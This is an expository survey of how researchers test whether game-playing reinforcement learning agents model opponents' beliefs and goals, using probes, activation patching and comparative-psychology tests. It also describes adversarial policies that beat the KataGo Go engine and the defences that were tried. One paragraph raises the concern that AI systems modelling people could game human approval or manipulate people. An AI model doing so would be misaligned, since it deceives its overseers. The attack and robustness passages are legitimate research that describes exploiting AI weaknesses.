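# Representations of other agents' goals and beliefs in game-playing and multi-agent reinforcement learning agents

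## How game-playing agents are trained and how their internal states are read

A game-playing agent is a computer system, usually built around a neural network, that has learned to choose actions in a game or simulated world. Most such games involve other players, and a strong agent often acts as if it knew what those players want, what cards they hold or what they will do next. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents together, want to know what produces this behavior. The agent may internally represent another player's goals and beliefs. It may only predict that player's next move, which the position on the board may be enough to do. Or it may represent nothing about the other player and have learned only which actions work well in which positions.

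Watching an agent win doesn't show whether it represents other agents' goals and beliefs. Researchers also need to know what the game required, how the agent learned to play it, and how to examine the trained network's internal states.

### What the games demand

Chess is a game of perfect information, meaning that both players see the whole position. Poker is a game of imperfect information because each player sees only part of it. A player with two kings sees the same table whether the opponent holds aces or a weak hand. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library of games for research, classifies chess and Go as games of perfect information, and Liar's Dice and two small versions of poker as games of imperfect information. Hidden information makes opponent models easier to study, because a researcher can compare the opponent's actual cards with what the agent's network represents.

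Games also differ in how much the players' interests align. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs add up to zero, as when a chess win counts as +1 for one player and −1 for the other. In a cooperative game, everyone receives the same payoff. For example, the players of Hanabi, a card game in which each player sees every hand except their own, share a single score. General-sum games lie in between, as when two drivers meet at a narrow bridge and both want to avoid a crash, but each wants to cross first.

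A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with each sign equally likely. A player who does this doesn't need to predict the opponent, since no opponent can come out ahead on average. If a player instead chooses rock half the time and splits the rest evenly, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, gaining an average of a quarter of a point per round. *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (2019) uses the term *exploitability* for distance from equilibrium, which measures this kind of weakness. Strong play in a two-player zero-sum game is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that an agent models other agents.

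### How the agents learn

A policy network assigns a probability to each possible move in a position. At the start of a chess game, for example, it might give 40% to advancing the king's pawn two squares. A value network estimates the expected result from a position, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). A player with an extra queen might get 0.9. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a score, called a reward, and a training procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more probable. An agent rewarded for leaving a maze, for example, becomes more likely to take the turns that led to the exit.

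Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, combined these components in AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go given only their rules. One network computes both outputs, (p, v) = f(s), where s is the position, p is the list of move probabilities and v is the expected result. The network starts with random weights and learns by self-play, meaning that it plays both sides of each training game, such as White and Black in chess.

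The agent combines its network with tree search, which tries out sequences of moves and replies before the agent chooses a move. In chess, it might follow a pawn capture through the recapture and the check after that. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many simulated continuations. Each simulation favours moves that the policy gives a high probability, that have led to good values and that the search has rarely tried. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studied a training run with 800 simulations before every move. The policy limits the breadth of the tree, and the value estimate limits its depth because the search can stop at a position and use the network's estimate instead of playing to the end (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). With this selective search, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second,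 compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, and lost none of their 100 games.

The search results then serve as the network's lesson. Training reduces the quantity

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

in which z is the actual result of the game, π the share of its attention that the search gave to each move, and θ the network's weights. The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result: a position valued at 0.2 in a game that ended in a loss contributes (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. The second pulls the policy towards the moves that the search preferred. The third keeps the weights small.

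This formula has no term for the opponent. The search has to supply the opponent's moves, and in Murphy's description it takes them from the agent's own policy with the roles reversed. The programmers turn the board around in the input so that the player to move is always on the same side and one network can play both sides. Every AlphaZero agent therefore has an opponent model in a limited sense, because its designers built a copy of the agent into the search. This doesn't settle whether the network also learns a model of the opponent during training. Many agents in simulated worlds have no search and act directly from a policy network, often one with a memory (a hidden state) that can retain, for example, where another agent stood before it went behind a wall.

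Language models train on many descriptions of people who want things, believe things and make mistakes. If such a model keeps track of a character's beliefs, it probably learned to do so from that text. Agents trained by self-play had no such text. McGrath and colleagues chose to study AlphaZero for a similar reason. It learned without any human games, whereas other networks might contain human concepts only because people produced their training data. If a self-play agent represents other players, either it learned the representation through play or its designers built it in. Researchers need to check for the second possibility every time, because programmers supply both the search and the input channel that marks whose turn it is.

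Whether game-playing agents model their opponents matters to safety researchers for a practical reason. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) urges more work on advanced AI that doesn't model people. One concern is that when a system has a good model of what human judges approve of, their approval of a design is weaker evidence that the design is good. Another is that a psychological model of people makes it easier to manipulate them. A related proposal, STEM AI, would limit a system's training to science, engineering and mathematics. The paper also suggests that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world is less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Game agents offer a small-scale test of whether leaving out human data is enough. If they learn to model opponents through play alone, then excluding human data does not guarantee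 that a system won't model other agents, though a model of a Go opponent falls far short of a model of a person.

The main argument against a strict ban on human models is that people have to supervise these systems. Supervisors who judge a system's reasoning as well as its final answers give it information about themselves, so a strict ban would rule out a kind of oversight that might add more safety than the ban does. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is not obvious how to make good use of a system with no model of people, and that even abstract puzzles contain information about their designers.

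### How researchers read a network

When a network processes a position, each unit produces a number called its activation. In AlphaZero's chess network, each of the 20 main layers produces 16,384 activations. These are unlabelled, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen fact from the activations, such as whether the side to move still has both bishops. In ablation, researchers set an activation to zero or to its average and check which behaviours fail. If the agent stops defending its king, the activation mattered for defence. In activation patching, they replace an activation with its value from a different input, such as a position in which the opponent threatens the other wing, and check whether the agent's move changes accordingly.

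An invented network, small enough to check by hand, shows how the tools can disagree. An agent guards two gates. An attacker approaches with a flag, a shield and a hat, each red or blue, with all combinations equally common. The attacker goes for the left gate if the flag and shield match and the right gate if they differ. The hat's colour has no effect on this choice. The network's first layer has three units, F, S and H, which copy the colours of the flag, shield and hat (0 for red, 1 for blue). Its second layer has two units, P = F + S and Q = max(0, F + S − 1). The output is P − 2Q, where 0 sends the agent to the left gate and 1 sends it to the right.

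| Flag | Shield | P | Q | Output | Guard goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | 0 | 0 | 0 | left |
| red | blue | 1 | 0 | 1 | right |
| blue | red | 1 | 0 | 1 | right |
| blue | blue | 2 | 1 | 0 | left |

A probe trained on the first layer to read the hat's colour scores 100%, because H is a copy of that colour. But patching H with its value from a run with the other hat never moves the guard, so the network does not use the colour.

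The attacker's target behaves the opposite way. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. On the first layer, no choice of weights sorts more than three of the four rows correctly, so the probe cannot beat 75%. Yet the guard's choice depends only on the target, which is set by whether the two colours match. Copying F and S from a red-and-blue run into a red-and-red run makes the guard switch gates. Copying them from a blue-and-blue run changes both colours but not the target, and the guard keeps the same gate. One layer later, a linear probe on P and Q scores 100%. *Excess Separability* (2026) makes the general point that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the place tested.

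The first layer arguably holds only the information needed to work out the attacker's target. The problem with training a more powerful probe when a linear one fails is that the new probe would find the target in this layer only by comparing the colours itself.

### What a probe's score is worth

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether a probe score of 87.8 is high or low, which can't be answered without a baseline. The easiest baseline to beat is chance, meaning the score of a guesser who ignores the activations. If an opponent folds nine poker hands in ten, always guessing "fold" is 90% accurate. A second baseline is the same probe trained on the raw input. In the toy network, a probe trained on the colours themselves gets 100% on the hat, so the perfect score from the network's activations is not a discovery. A third is an untrained network, because random weights still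 mix the inputs in many ways, and some of the mixtures happen to be useful. If the toy had a second layer of fifty units with random weights and thresholds, a linear probe would almost certainly recover the attacker's target from it.

In chess, McGrath and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the board input and on each layer, and found that many human concepts were easier to predict from the layers. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, which makes 75% accuracy a score of 0.5. They also trained probes on a random target to check that the method could not predict arbitrary targets. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had turned a similar check into a measure by training the probe a second time on randomly assigned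 labels, which it can only memorise, and subtracting the second accuracy from the first. If a probe's accuracy is high but the difference is small, its accuracy is largely due to its own capacity.

Even a well-controlled probe score does not show that the network uses the information the probe found. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this on language networks by building training sets in which a chosen property, such as the tense of a verb, could not help with the task. Probes could still detect such properties in the trained networks. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, examined the same question in an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. They probed for patterns that human players learn, using scrambled boards as the control, and then set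 up positions in which the agent would win only by completing the pattern. By the end of training, the agent could use all the connecting patterns they tested. These results are good evidence that the agent both encodes the patterns and uses them in play, but Lovering and colleagues did not show that failing to register a pattern leads the agent to fail to play it. McGrath and colleagues likewise describe their chess probes as evidence of correlation only.

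### What intervention adds

Patching and ablation provide causal evidence, but they have complications of their own. In the toy network, setting F to zero has the same effect as making the flag red. This changes nothing if the flag was already red, and sends the guard to the wrong gate if it was blue. Setting F to its average, 0.5, makes the output 0.5 whatever the shield, halfway between the gates, which is closer to what removing information should do. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. They generally prefer patching to either kind of ablation, because the researcher can choose two inputs that differ in one respect and test for that respect alone. The result is limited to that difference, so comparing attackers who differ only in their hats would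 never reveal what F and S do.

The direction of the patch also matters. Copying an activation from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Suppose the toy had two copies of the flag unit and its second layer used whichever was larger. Wiping out one copy would change nothing, which could wrongly suggest that the flag was irrelevant, but raising one copy from 0 to 1 in a red-flag run would send the guard to the other gate. Real networks contain such backups. In one language-model case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, other components made up for about 70% of what an ablated component had contributed, so the ablation revealed less than a third of that component's effect.

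## Stating the claim: predicting behaviour or attributing beliefs and goals

The claim that an agent "models its opponent" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support the others. Suppose an agent competes for food with a rival in a building with several rooms. The weakest claim is that a probe can recover some fact about the rival, such as which food it wants, from the agent's activations. A stronger claim is that the agent uses this fact to choose its moves. A third claim, stronger still, is that the network keeps a separate variable for the rival, which can differ from the agent's own information and from the true state of the building. The strongest claim is that the network represents the rival's beliefs and goals separately and combines them to predict the rival's behaviour in situations that never came up in training.

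The four claims form a ladder, since each builds on the ones above it in this table.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable: training has made information about the rival readable in the activations | A probe beats the same probe trained on the raw input and on an untrained network | Probes on every layer do no better than those baselines |
| Used: the information affects the agent's choices | Patching it changes the agent's move in the way the new value predicts | Patching it, along with any backup copies, leaves the agent's move unchanged |
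| Agent-specific: the network has a separate variable for this rival | The variable follows the rival's knowledge when the agent knows better, and patching it changes only the agent's response to that rival | The variable follows the true state of the world, or the agent's own knowledge, whenever the rival's differs |
| Factored: the variable has separate parts for belief and goal | Patching the belief alone gives the right prediction for the new belief with the old goal, even for pairs absent from training | Predictions for the absent pairs are no better than chance, or no patch can change one part without the other |

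In the toy guard network, a probe read the hat's colour perfectly although the guard never used it, so decoding information from a network does not show that the network uses it. The agent-specific claim can be tested only when the rival and the agent know different things. In chess, both players see the same board, so a variable for where the opponent thinks the pieces are would always match the board itself, and no experiment on ordinary positions could distinguish the two. The rival in the building is better suited to the test because it may have been elsewhere when someone moved the bread.

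A network doesn't need separate layers to process a separate variable for a rival's beliefs or goals. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes simulation theory as the view that people predict others by asking how they themselves would behave with the other person's beliefs and desires. A network could likewise predict a rival by reusing the layers that choose its own moves. The agent-specific claim would still hold if the network could feed those layers the rival's knowledge in place of its own.

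### Two routes to the same prediction

Write h for everything the agent has observed about the rival so far, and a for the rival's next action. Behaviour prediction learns the probability P(a | h) directly. Mental-state attribution first infers a belief b and a goal g, then works out what a player with that belief and goal would do:

P(a | h) = Σ P(a | b, g) · P(b, g | h), summed over all pairs of b and g.

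A model that predicts an agent's actions from its belief and goal assumes that, once these are known, the agent's history adds no information about its next action. Two histories that lead to the same belief and goal must therefore give the same prediction. But a large enough table of P(a | h), the probability of each action a given each history h, can match this model on every history in the training data, so accuracy on those histories can't show which of the two a network has learned.

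Different combinations of belief and goal can also produce the same behaviour. Suppose the building has four rooms in a ring, numbered 0 to 3. Apples, bread, cheese and dates are always in that order around the ring, but the room with the apples varies. The rival reads a note at the entrance that gives the number of the apple room, though the note may be out of date. It then walks to the room where it expects to find the food it wants.

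| Note puts apples in | Wants apples | Wants bread | Wants cheese | Wants dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| room 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| room 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| room 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| room 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If the rival walks to room 2, four of the 16 pairs of goal and belief fit. It may want apples and believe they are in room 2, or it may want dates and believe the apples are in room 3. Watching it make the same trip again doesn't help. The agent needs separate evidence about either the goal or the belief, such as a look at the note, to work out the other.

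Now suppose the agent can't read the note but can see its paper, which comes in four colours, one for each room the note might name. The rival's cap also comes in four colours, one for each food it might want. A lookup table needs 16 entries, one for each pairing of paper and cap. A factored model needs 8, four to turn paper colours into beliefs and four to turn cap colours into goals, plus the rule that the rival goes where it expects its food to be. The rule also takes up some of a network's capacity, so the saving is modest at this size. With ten beliefs and ten goals, the factored model would need 20 entries and the lookup table 100.

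The more useful difference between the lookup table and the factored model appears when the researcher leaves some pairings out of training, such as the four on the diagonal of the table, from "apples in room 0, wants apples" to "apples in room 3, wants dates". Each colour still appears in three pairings. The lookup table has no entries for the missing four, so a guess is right one time in four, while the factored model gets all of them right. Seven pairings would be enough to fill in the other nine, provided they cover one full row and one full column. Each missing room number equals the known number in its row plus the known number in its column, minus the number where the full row and full column cross, counting round the ring.

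This held-out-combination test has to hold out pairs of values rather than single values. If the agent has never seen a blue cap, neither a factored model nor a lookup table could have learned what the cap means.

### The behaviour-rule objection

A pass still doesn't show that the agent represents a belief. The factored model could assign a number to each paper colour and each cap colour and add the two, without representing what the rival thinks.

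Researchers on animal cognition have argued over this objection for decades. In 1978, David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind, meaning the ability to attribute mental states to others. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, gives a strict account of what this ability would require. A chimpanzee might judge that another sees a predator because it is daylight, the other's eyes are open and nothing blocks its view. To have a theory of mind, the first chimpanzee must treat seeing as a further fact, inferred from those conditions, that explains why the other runs away.

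Woodruff and Premack's 1979 experiment shows how easily training with rewards can produce behaviour that looks like attributing goals or beliefs but doesn't require it. Chimpanzees saw which of two containers held food and could point a trainer to either one. A trainer in green shared the food, while a trainer in white kept it. The chimpanzees learned to point the trainer in white to the empty container, which looks like deception. But as Heyes (2014) explains in *Animal mindreading*, they may only have learned that pointing to the empty container is rewarded when the trainer wears white. A reinforcement learning agent's training likewise requires only that it link a visible cue to a rewarded action.

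A later experiment by Daniel Povinelli and colleagues tried to rule out such links with a transfer test. Chimpanzees first learned to trust pointing from a trainer who had been in the room when the food was hidden over pointing from one who had been outside. In the test, both trainers stayed in the room, but one had a bag over his head. The chimpanzees preferred the trainer without the bag over 30 trials, but they chose at chance in the first five, so they may have learned a new cue during the test. Freezing a trained agent's weights before testing it removes most of this problem. An agent with memory can still pick up a cue within an episode, so researchers should analyse its first encounters separately.

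Penn and Povinelli (2007), in *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess anything remotely resembling...*, make this objection in general terms. They also note that researchers largely disagree about what would count as grasping the idea of a mental state in an animal that can't speak. The same objection applies to experiments that impressed many researchers. For example, a subordinate chimpanzee is more willing to go for food if a dominant one did not see where it was hidden. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* quotes Josep Call and Michael Tomasello's conclusion that chimpanzees do have a theory of mind in a broad sense, though probably not an understanding of false beliefs. Sceptics reply that the subordinate needs to know only that a competitor who was visible during the hiding tends to get the food.

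A subject could pass even a false-belief test, which checks whether the subject expects someone to act on a mistaken belief, by using a rule about behaviour, without attributing beliefs. Josef Perner's version of such a rule is that a person who saw an object put in one place, and didn't see it moved to another, will look in the first place. *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) reviews a later study in which great apes passed a false-belief test, as measured by their eye movements. That result did not by itself exclude the possibility that the apes used Perner's rule.

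Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, replies that inventing an alternative explanation is not enough to cancel the evidence. She argues that the experiments support the mindreading hypothesis, while the behaviour-reading alternatives lack such support. Heyes is more sceptical about animal mindreading but also thinks the objection is badly framed. She argues that researchers take seriously any rule they can put into words, even without evidence for it, and overlook simpler processes that experiments have already documented.

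In her best example, adults count the dots on a screen more slowly when a human figure in the middle faces only some of them, as if they couldn't help registering what the figure sees. The slowdown is just as large when an arrow replaces the figure. Game researchers could use the same control by replacing the rival with an object that moves in the same way but has no goals. If the variable thought to represent the rival's beliefs responds equally to the object, it probably tracks movement.

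The objection that an agent could be following a behaviour rule is harder to answer for animals than for networks. Nobody has a full record of a chimpanzee's life before the experiment, but a researcher can log every game a network trains on and patch the variable that a proposed rule relies on. For networks, the objection therefore becomes a claim about a particular mechanism, and researchers can ask whoever raises it to find that mechanism.

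The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A chess computer was one of his early examples. The stance helps to explain why people describe game agents as having beliefs and goals, but a researcher who takes it towards an agent has not shown that the agent attributes beliefs or goals to its rival. Dennett's view also judges such attributions by how well they predict behaviour. By that standard, the difference between a rule and a belief matters where the two give different predictions, so tests have to go beyond familiar cases.

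### Intervening variables and the goggles test

Andrew Whiten suggested that an animal reads minds if it uses a single intervening variable for another animal, such as "she knows there is food in that place", to connect many different cues with many different responses. The proposal starts from the way psychologists explain thirst. Water deprivation, dry food and a saline injection each make a rat press a lever for water, drink more and tolerate bitter-tasting water. Linking each cause directly to each effect takes nine links, but only six are needed if they all pass through one variable, thirst. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* calls Whiten's proposal the nearest thing to a criterion that both sides of the dispute could accept.

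In the food building, the rival might learn where the apples are by reading the note, looking through a window or following another player. The agent might respond by racing the rival to them, blocking a door or hiding food elsewhere. To apply Whiten's test, a researcher would give the rival a new way to learn where the apples are, which had never been followed by reward or failure, and check whether the agent still responds in its usual ways.

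Heyes objects that separate links could also pass this test. The new cue might look like an old one, or the two might have become associated by often occurring together, as in conditioning experiments on rats. With a network, activation patching offers a more direct check. A researcher can copy the supposed belief variable from a run in which the rival read a note into a run in which it looked through a window. If one variable connects all the cues and responses, the patch should change the racing, the blocking and the hiding together, which nine separate links would give no reason to expect.

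The goggles test is designed so that visible cues alone can't give the answer. In Heyes's original design, a chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles with differently coloured rims and finds that it can see through one pair but not the other. It doesn't see anyone else wear them until the test, when two trainers each put on a pair while a third person hides food. Each trainer then points to a container. From a distance the goggles differ only in the colour of their rims. The experimenter doesn't consistently reward either choice, so the chimpanzee can't learn the answer during the test. If it picks the container indicated by the trainer in see-through goggles, it has apparently used its own experience to work out what someone else could see.

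There are still few results from animals, and they are mixed. A pilot study with two or three chimpanzees found no sign of the ability, but each animal had only 16 to 24 trials. *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test* (2019) reports a positive result, while *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* reports a negative one. Robert Lurz and Perner have argued that behaviour rules could explain success even on this test. For instance, a sceptic might say the animal has learned that nobody wearing red rims can find things, which is a rule about what wearers do.

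A version for game agents would be easy to program. An item could blind whoever carries it, and the agent could learn this by carrying it. In self-play, however, the agent would normally meet copies of itself with the same item and could learn directly how a blinded opponent behaves, so the researcher would have to remove those encounters from training. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because many networks receive the agent's own position and the rival's through different input channels, and nothing built into them makes what is learned from one apply to the other.

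### Minimal theory of mind

Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly propose a lower standard, minimal theory of mind, which still requires more than a list of cues. Heyes summarises its four principles. The first is that some movements have goals. The second is that an agent must have encountered an object before it can act on it, and whether it encounters the object depends on distance, lighting and the direction the agent faces. The third is that an agent *registers* an object at the place where it most recently encountered it. The fourth is that when the agent acts on the object, it acts as if the object were still there.

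A registration is like a belief in that it can be wrong and it guides action, but it can't concern an object that never existed. An experiment could use this limit to test whether an agent tracks only registrations. Such an agent should predict that a rival will return to the room where it last saw bread, even after someone has moved the bread. It should fail to predict where the rival will go when a false note sends the rival looking for dates that were never in the building. Registrations also can't capture a card player's view of an opponent's hand, which is usually a spread of probabilities over cards the player has never seen.

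Heyes thinks this is about the right standard for animals, although she observes that all four principles could be rewritten as behaviour rules. She takes this as a reason to revise the idea of behaviour reading rather than the theory. The proposal is useful for studying trained networks because it gives researchers something specific to look for, a record of which player last saw which object where. If this record tracks what the rival has seen rather than the object's true location, it would support the agent-specific claim. If the network can also combine the record with the rival's goal in new pairings, that would support a limited form of the factored claim.

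### Inverse planning and formal definitions

Chris Baker and colleagues turned the factored account into a working model of how people interpret behaviour, called Bayesian theory of mind. Planning goes from beliefs and goals to actions. Inverse planning uses Bayes' rule to go the other way:

P(b, g | h) ∝ P(h | b, g) · P(b, g).

The term P(h | b, g) comes from a planner that usually picks good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. In the food building, suppose the rival goes to the room it intends 85% of the time and to each of the others 5% of the time, and that all four foods are equally likely goals at first. If the agent knows that the note put the apples in room 1 and sees the rival go to room 2, the probability that the rival wants bread rises from 25% to 85%. After a second identical trip, the probability is 0.85² / (0.85² + 3 × 0.05²), or about 99%. If the next note puts the apples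 in room 3, the model predicts that the rival will go to room 0 with a probability of about 84%, although the agent has never seen this rival read that note.

Baker and colleagues tested their model with films of a student looking for lunch. He walks past one food truck to check a parking spot he can't yet see, finds a second truck there and turns back to the first. Viewers conclude that he was hoping for a third truck, which wasn't there. A rule that infers preference from the final choice alone would not detect this preference.

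An inverse-planning model meets the factored standard because its designers write the belief and goal variables into it. It can serve as a benchmark for a learned network, but its success is not evidence that training produces the same structure. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) instead trains a system, ToMnet, to model other agents. In ToMnet, one network compresses an agent's past episodes into a "character" vector, a second compresses the current episode into a "mental state" vector, and a third uses both vectors to predict what the agent will do.

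This division is between what the network learns from earlier episodes and what it learns in the current one. It does not yet separate goals from beliefs, since a player's goal could influence either vector. Rabinowitz and colleagues train all three parts together on predictions, so a module may not contain what its name suggests. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) finds that few studies compare the two approaches. It criticises the learned models for needing large amounts of data and being hard to interpret, and the Bayesian ones for being hard to extend once built.

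Cuzzolin's definition of 2026 is broad enough to cover both. A learning process f takes a class of agents A and produces a model m, and the model takes an environment e and produces a set of "insights" o about the agent:

f(A) = m, m(e) = o.

Cuzzolin deliberately leaves the form of an insight open, so it may be an intention, an emotional state or the agent's most likely next decision. This makes the equations too loose to test whether a network attributes mental states, because a network that learned one table of favourite moves for each chess player would fit them without representing any beliefs or goals. Cuzzolin's principles also require several kinds of output, a measure of uncertainty and continual updating from experience. The last requirement is arguably too strict for this test, since it would exclude any game agent whose model of others stops changing when training ends.

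In *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (2018), Jaan Aru and Raul Vicente compared the learning signals of brains and machines and concluded that scaling up the algorithms of the time would probably not produce a human-level theory of mind. They later wrote *Mind the gap* (2023) with Aqeel Labash and Oriol Corcoll. According to Cuzzolin's summary, they urge researchers to study theory of mind in complex, open-ended environments, where shortcuts are less likely to work.

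In the food building, if the notes are always correct during training, an agent can take a shortcut and predict the rival's behaviour from the true location of the food, without representing any belief. Such coincidences would be rarer in a richer world, but it would also be harder to list every cue an agent might use and to keep chosen combinations out of training. The held-out-combination test is therefore still easier to run in small games, provided that the researcher checks which shortcuts the training games allowed.

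## Working out what the training opponents gave the agent reason to learn

Before examining a network's activations, a researcher can work out which facts about other players would have helped the agent during training. For example, an agent that met only one opponent had no use for a variable that distinguishes between opponents. This reasoning helps the researcher decide which claims about the network are plausible from the start and which need unusually strong evidence, but it can't prove what the network contains.

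### The opponent in self-play

AlphaZero's search uses the agent's own network for both players. At each turn, it turns the board around to the perspective of the player to move and changes the sign of the value, because whatever is good for one player is equally bad for the other. For example, if the search tries a move for White and the network values the resulting position at 0.3 for Black, the search records −0.3 for White.

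When the search uses one network for both players, it models the opponent as playing like the agent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that this makes sense in self-play, because the policy is playing against itself.

The copy plays imperfectly, though. Silver and colleagues add random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, so that the agent tries moves it would otherwise ignore. In training games, the agent also picks moves in proportion to the number of simulations each one received, so it plays a move that received 10% of the simulations one time in ten. In matches, it always plays the move with the most simulations. The value network learns from the training games, so its estimates reflect this randomness. With perfect play, every chess position is worth −1, 0 or 1. A value of 0.2 estimates the average result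 between two noisy copies of the agent.

### A reply that the opponent might miss

A small example shows what this assumption leaves out. An agent can choose between two moves. Move A leads to a draw, worth 0. Move B loses to one reply that is hard to find and wins against every other reply. If the opponent finds the right reply with probability p, then

V(B) = (1 − p) · (+1) + p · (−1) = 1 − 2p.

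Minimax, the rule of choosing the move with the best guaranteed result, assumes the opponent will find the reply, so it values B at −1 and picks A. But B is better than the draw whenever p, the probability that the opponent finds the reply, is below 50%. At 30%, for example, B is worth +0.4, compared with 0 for the draw.

A self-play agent learns a value close to the minimax one. If its copy finds the reply in 95% of training games, the agent learns a value of about −0.9 for B. The copy's misses in the other 5% raise the value slightly, but they reflect the agent's own error rate. The value also combines that error rate with everything else about the position in a single number.

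The agent has no variable that could store the other opponent's 30%. AlphaZero's network receives the last eight board positions and a few facts such as castling rights, none of which identifies the opponent. A blunder would be visible in the recent positions, but both sides in training always used the same network, so a blunder was no evidence that this opponent was weaker than usual. To use the 30%, a designer would have to replace the copy in the search with a model of the actual opponent. Some developers do adjust engines to beat weaker humans.

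Now suppose that the agent trains against a mixed group. Half of its opponents find the reply 30% of the time and half find it 90% of the time. The average is 60%, which makes B worth −0.2, so an agent that can't tell the two kinds apart should always play A and score 0. An agent that can tell them apart plays B against the first kind and A against the second, for an average of +0.2. Writing t for the opponent's type and m for the agent's move, the most that a type variable can be worth is

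gain = E[max V(m, t)] − max E[V(m, t)],

where E is the average over types and max picks the best move. In self-play there is only one type, and the gain is zero. It is also zero if the two kinds of opponent find the reply 60% and 90% of the time, because A is then the right move against both. Variety among opponents rewards a type variable only when it changes which move is best, and only when the agent can see some evidence of the type before it has to choose.

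### The attacks on KataGo

A self-play agent is more vulnerable to replies that it fails to find itself. If its copy finds the refutation of B only 2% of the time, the agent learns to value B at about +0.96 and will lose to anyone who knows the reply. Exploration noise helps uncover such replies, but Go has far too many positions for noise to reach them all.

Wang and colleagues found weaknesses of this kind in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine, which David Wu created using a version of AlphaZero's method. In Go, players take turns placing stones, and a player captures an opponent's connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it, known as its liberties. The researchers trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. When searching ahead, the adversary used KataGo's network, rather than its own, to choose KataGo's moves, so it had an opponent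 model by design.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. KataGo's pass was much like move B, because it lost the game if the adversary also passed but would probably have done no harm otherwise. The attack also shows how much a better opponent model can help. When KataGo used 8 simulations per move, the adversary won 15% of games if it modelled KataGo as playing without search, and 88% if it also simulated KataGo's search. After they restricted when KataGo could pass, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

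Training against the patched version produced a second, cyclic attack. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, which already makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million simulations, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Yet most amateurs can beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

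In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which a KataGo network from May 2023 beat in 94.1% of games without any search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Further training then restored much of the adversary's success.

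In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks trained in this way, along with two other defences, and found new adversaries that beat all of them. For one of the other defences, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

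| Defending network | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo December 2023, with more such training | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023 | "Gift", which is not cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo May 2024 | Cyclic with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
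| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round network at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same project, reports that the new cyclic attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when the defender ran 65,536 simulations.

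In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, it reduced the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. These were recorded games, so an adversary trained against the new network might succeed more often.

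### A missing opponent model or a misjudged position

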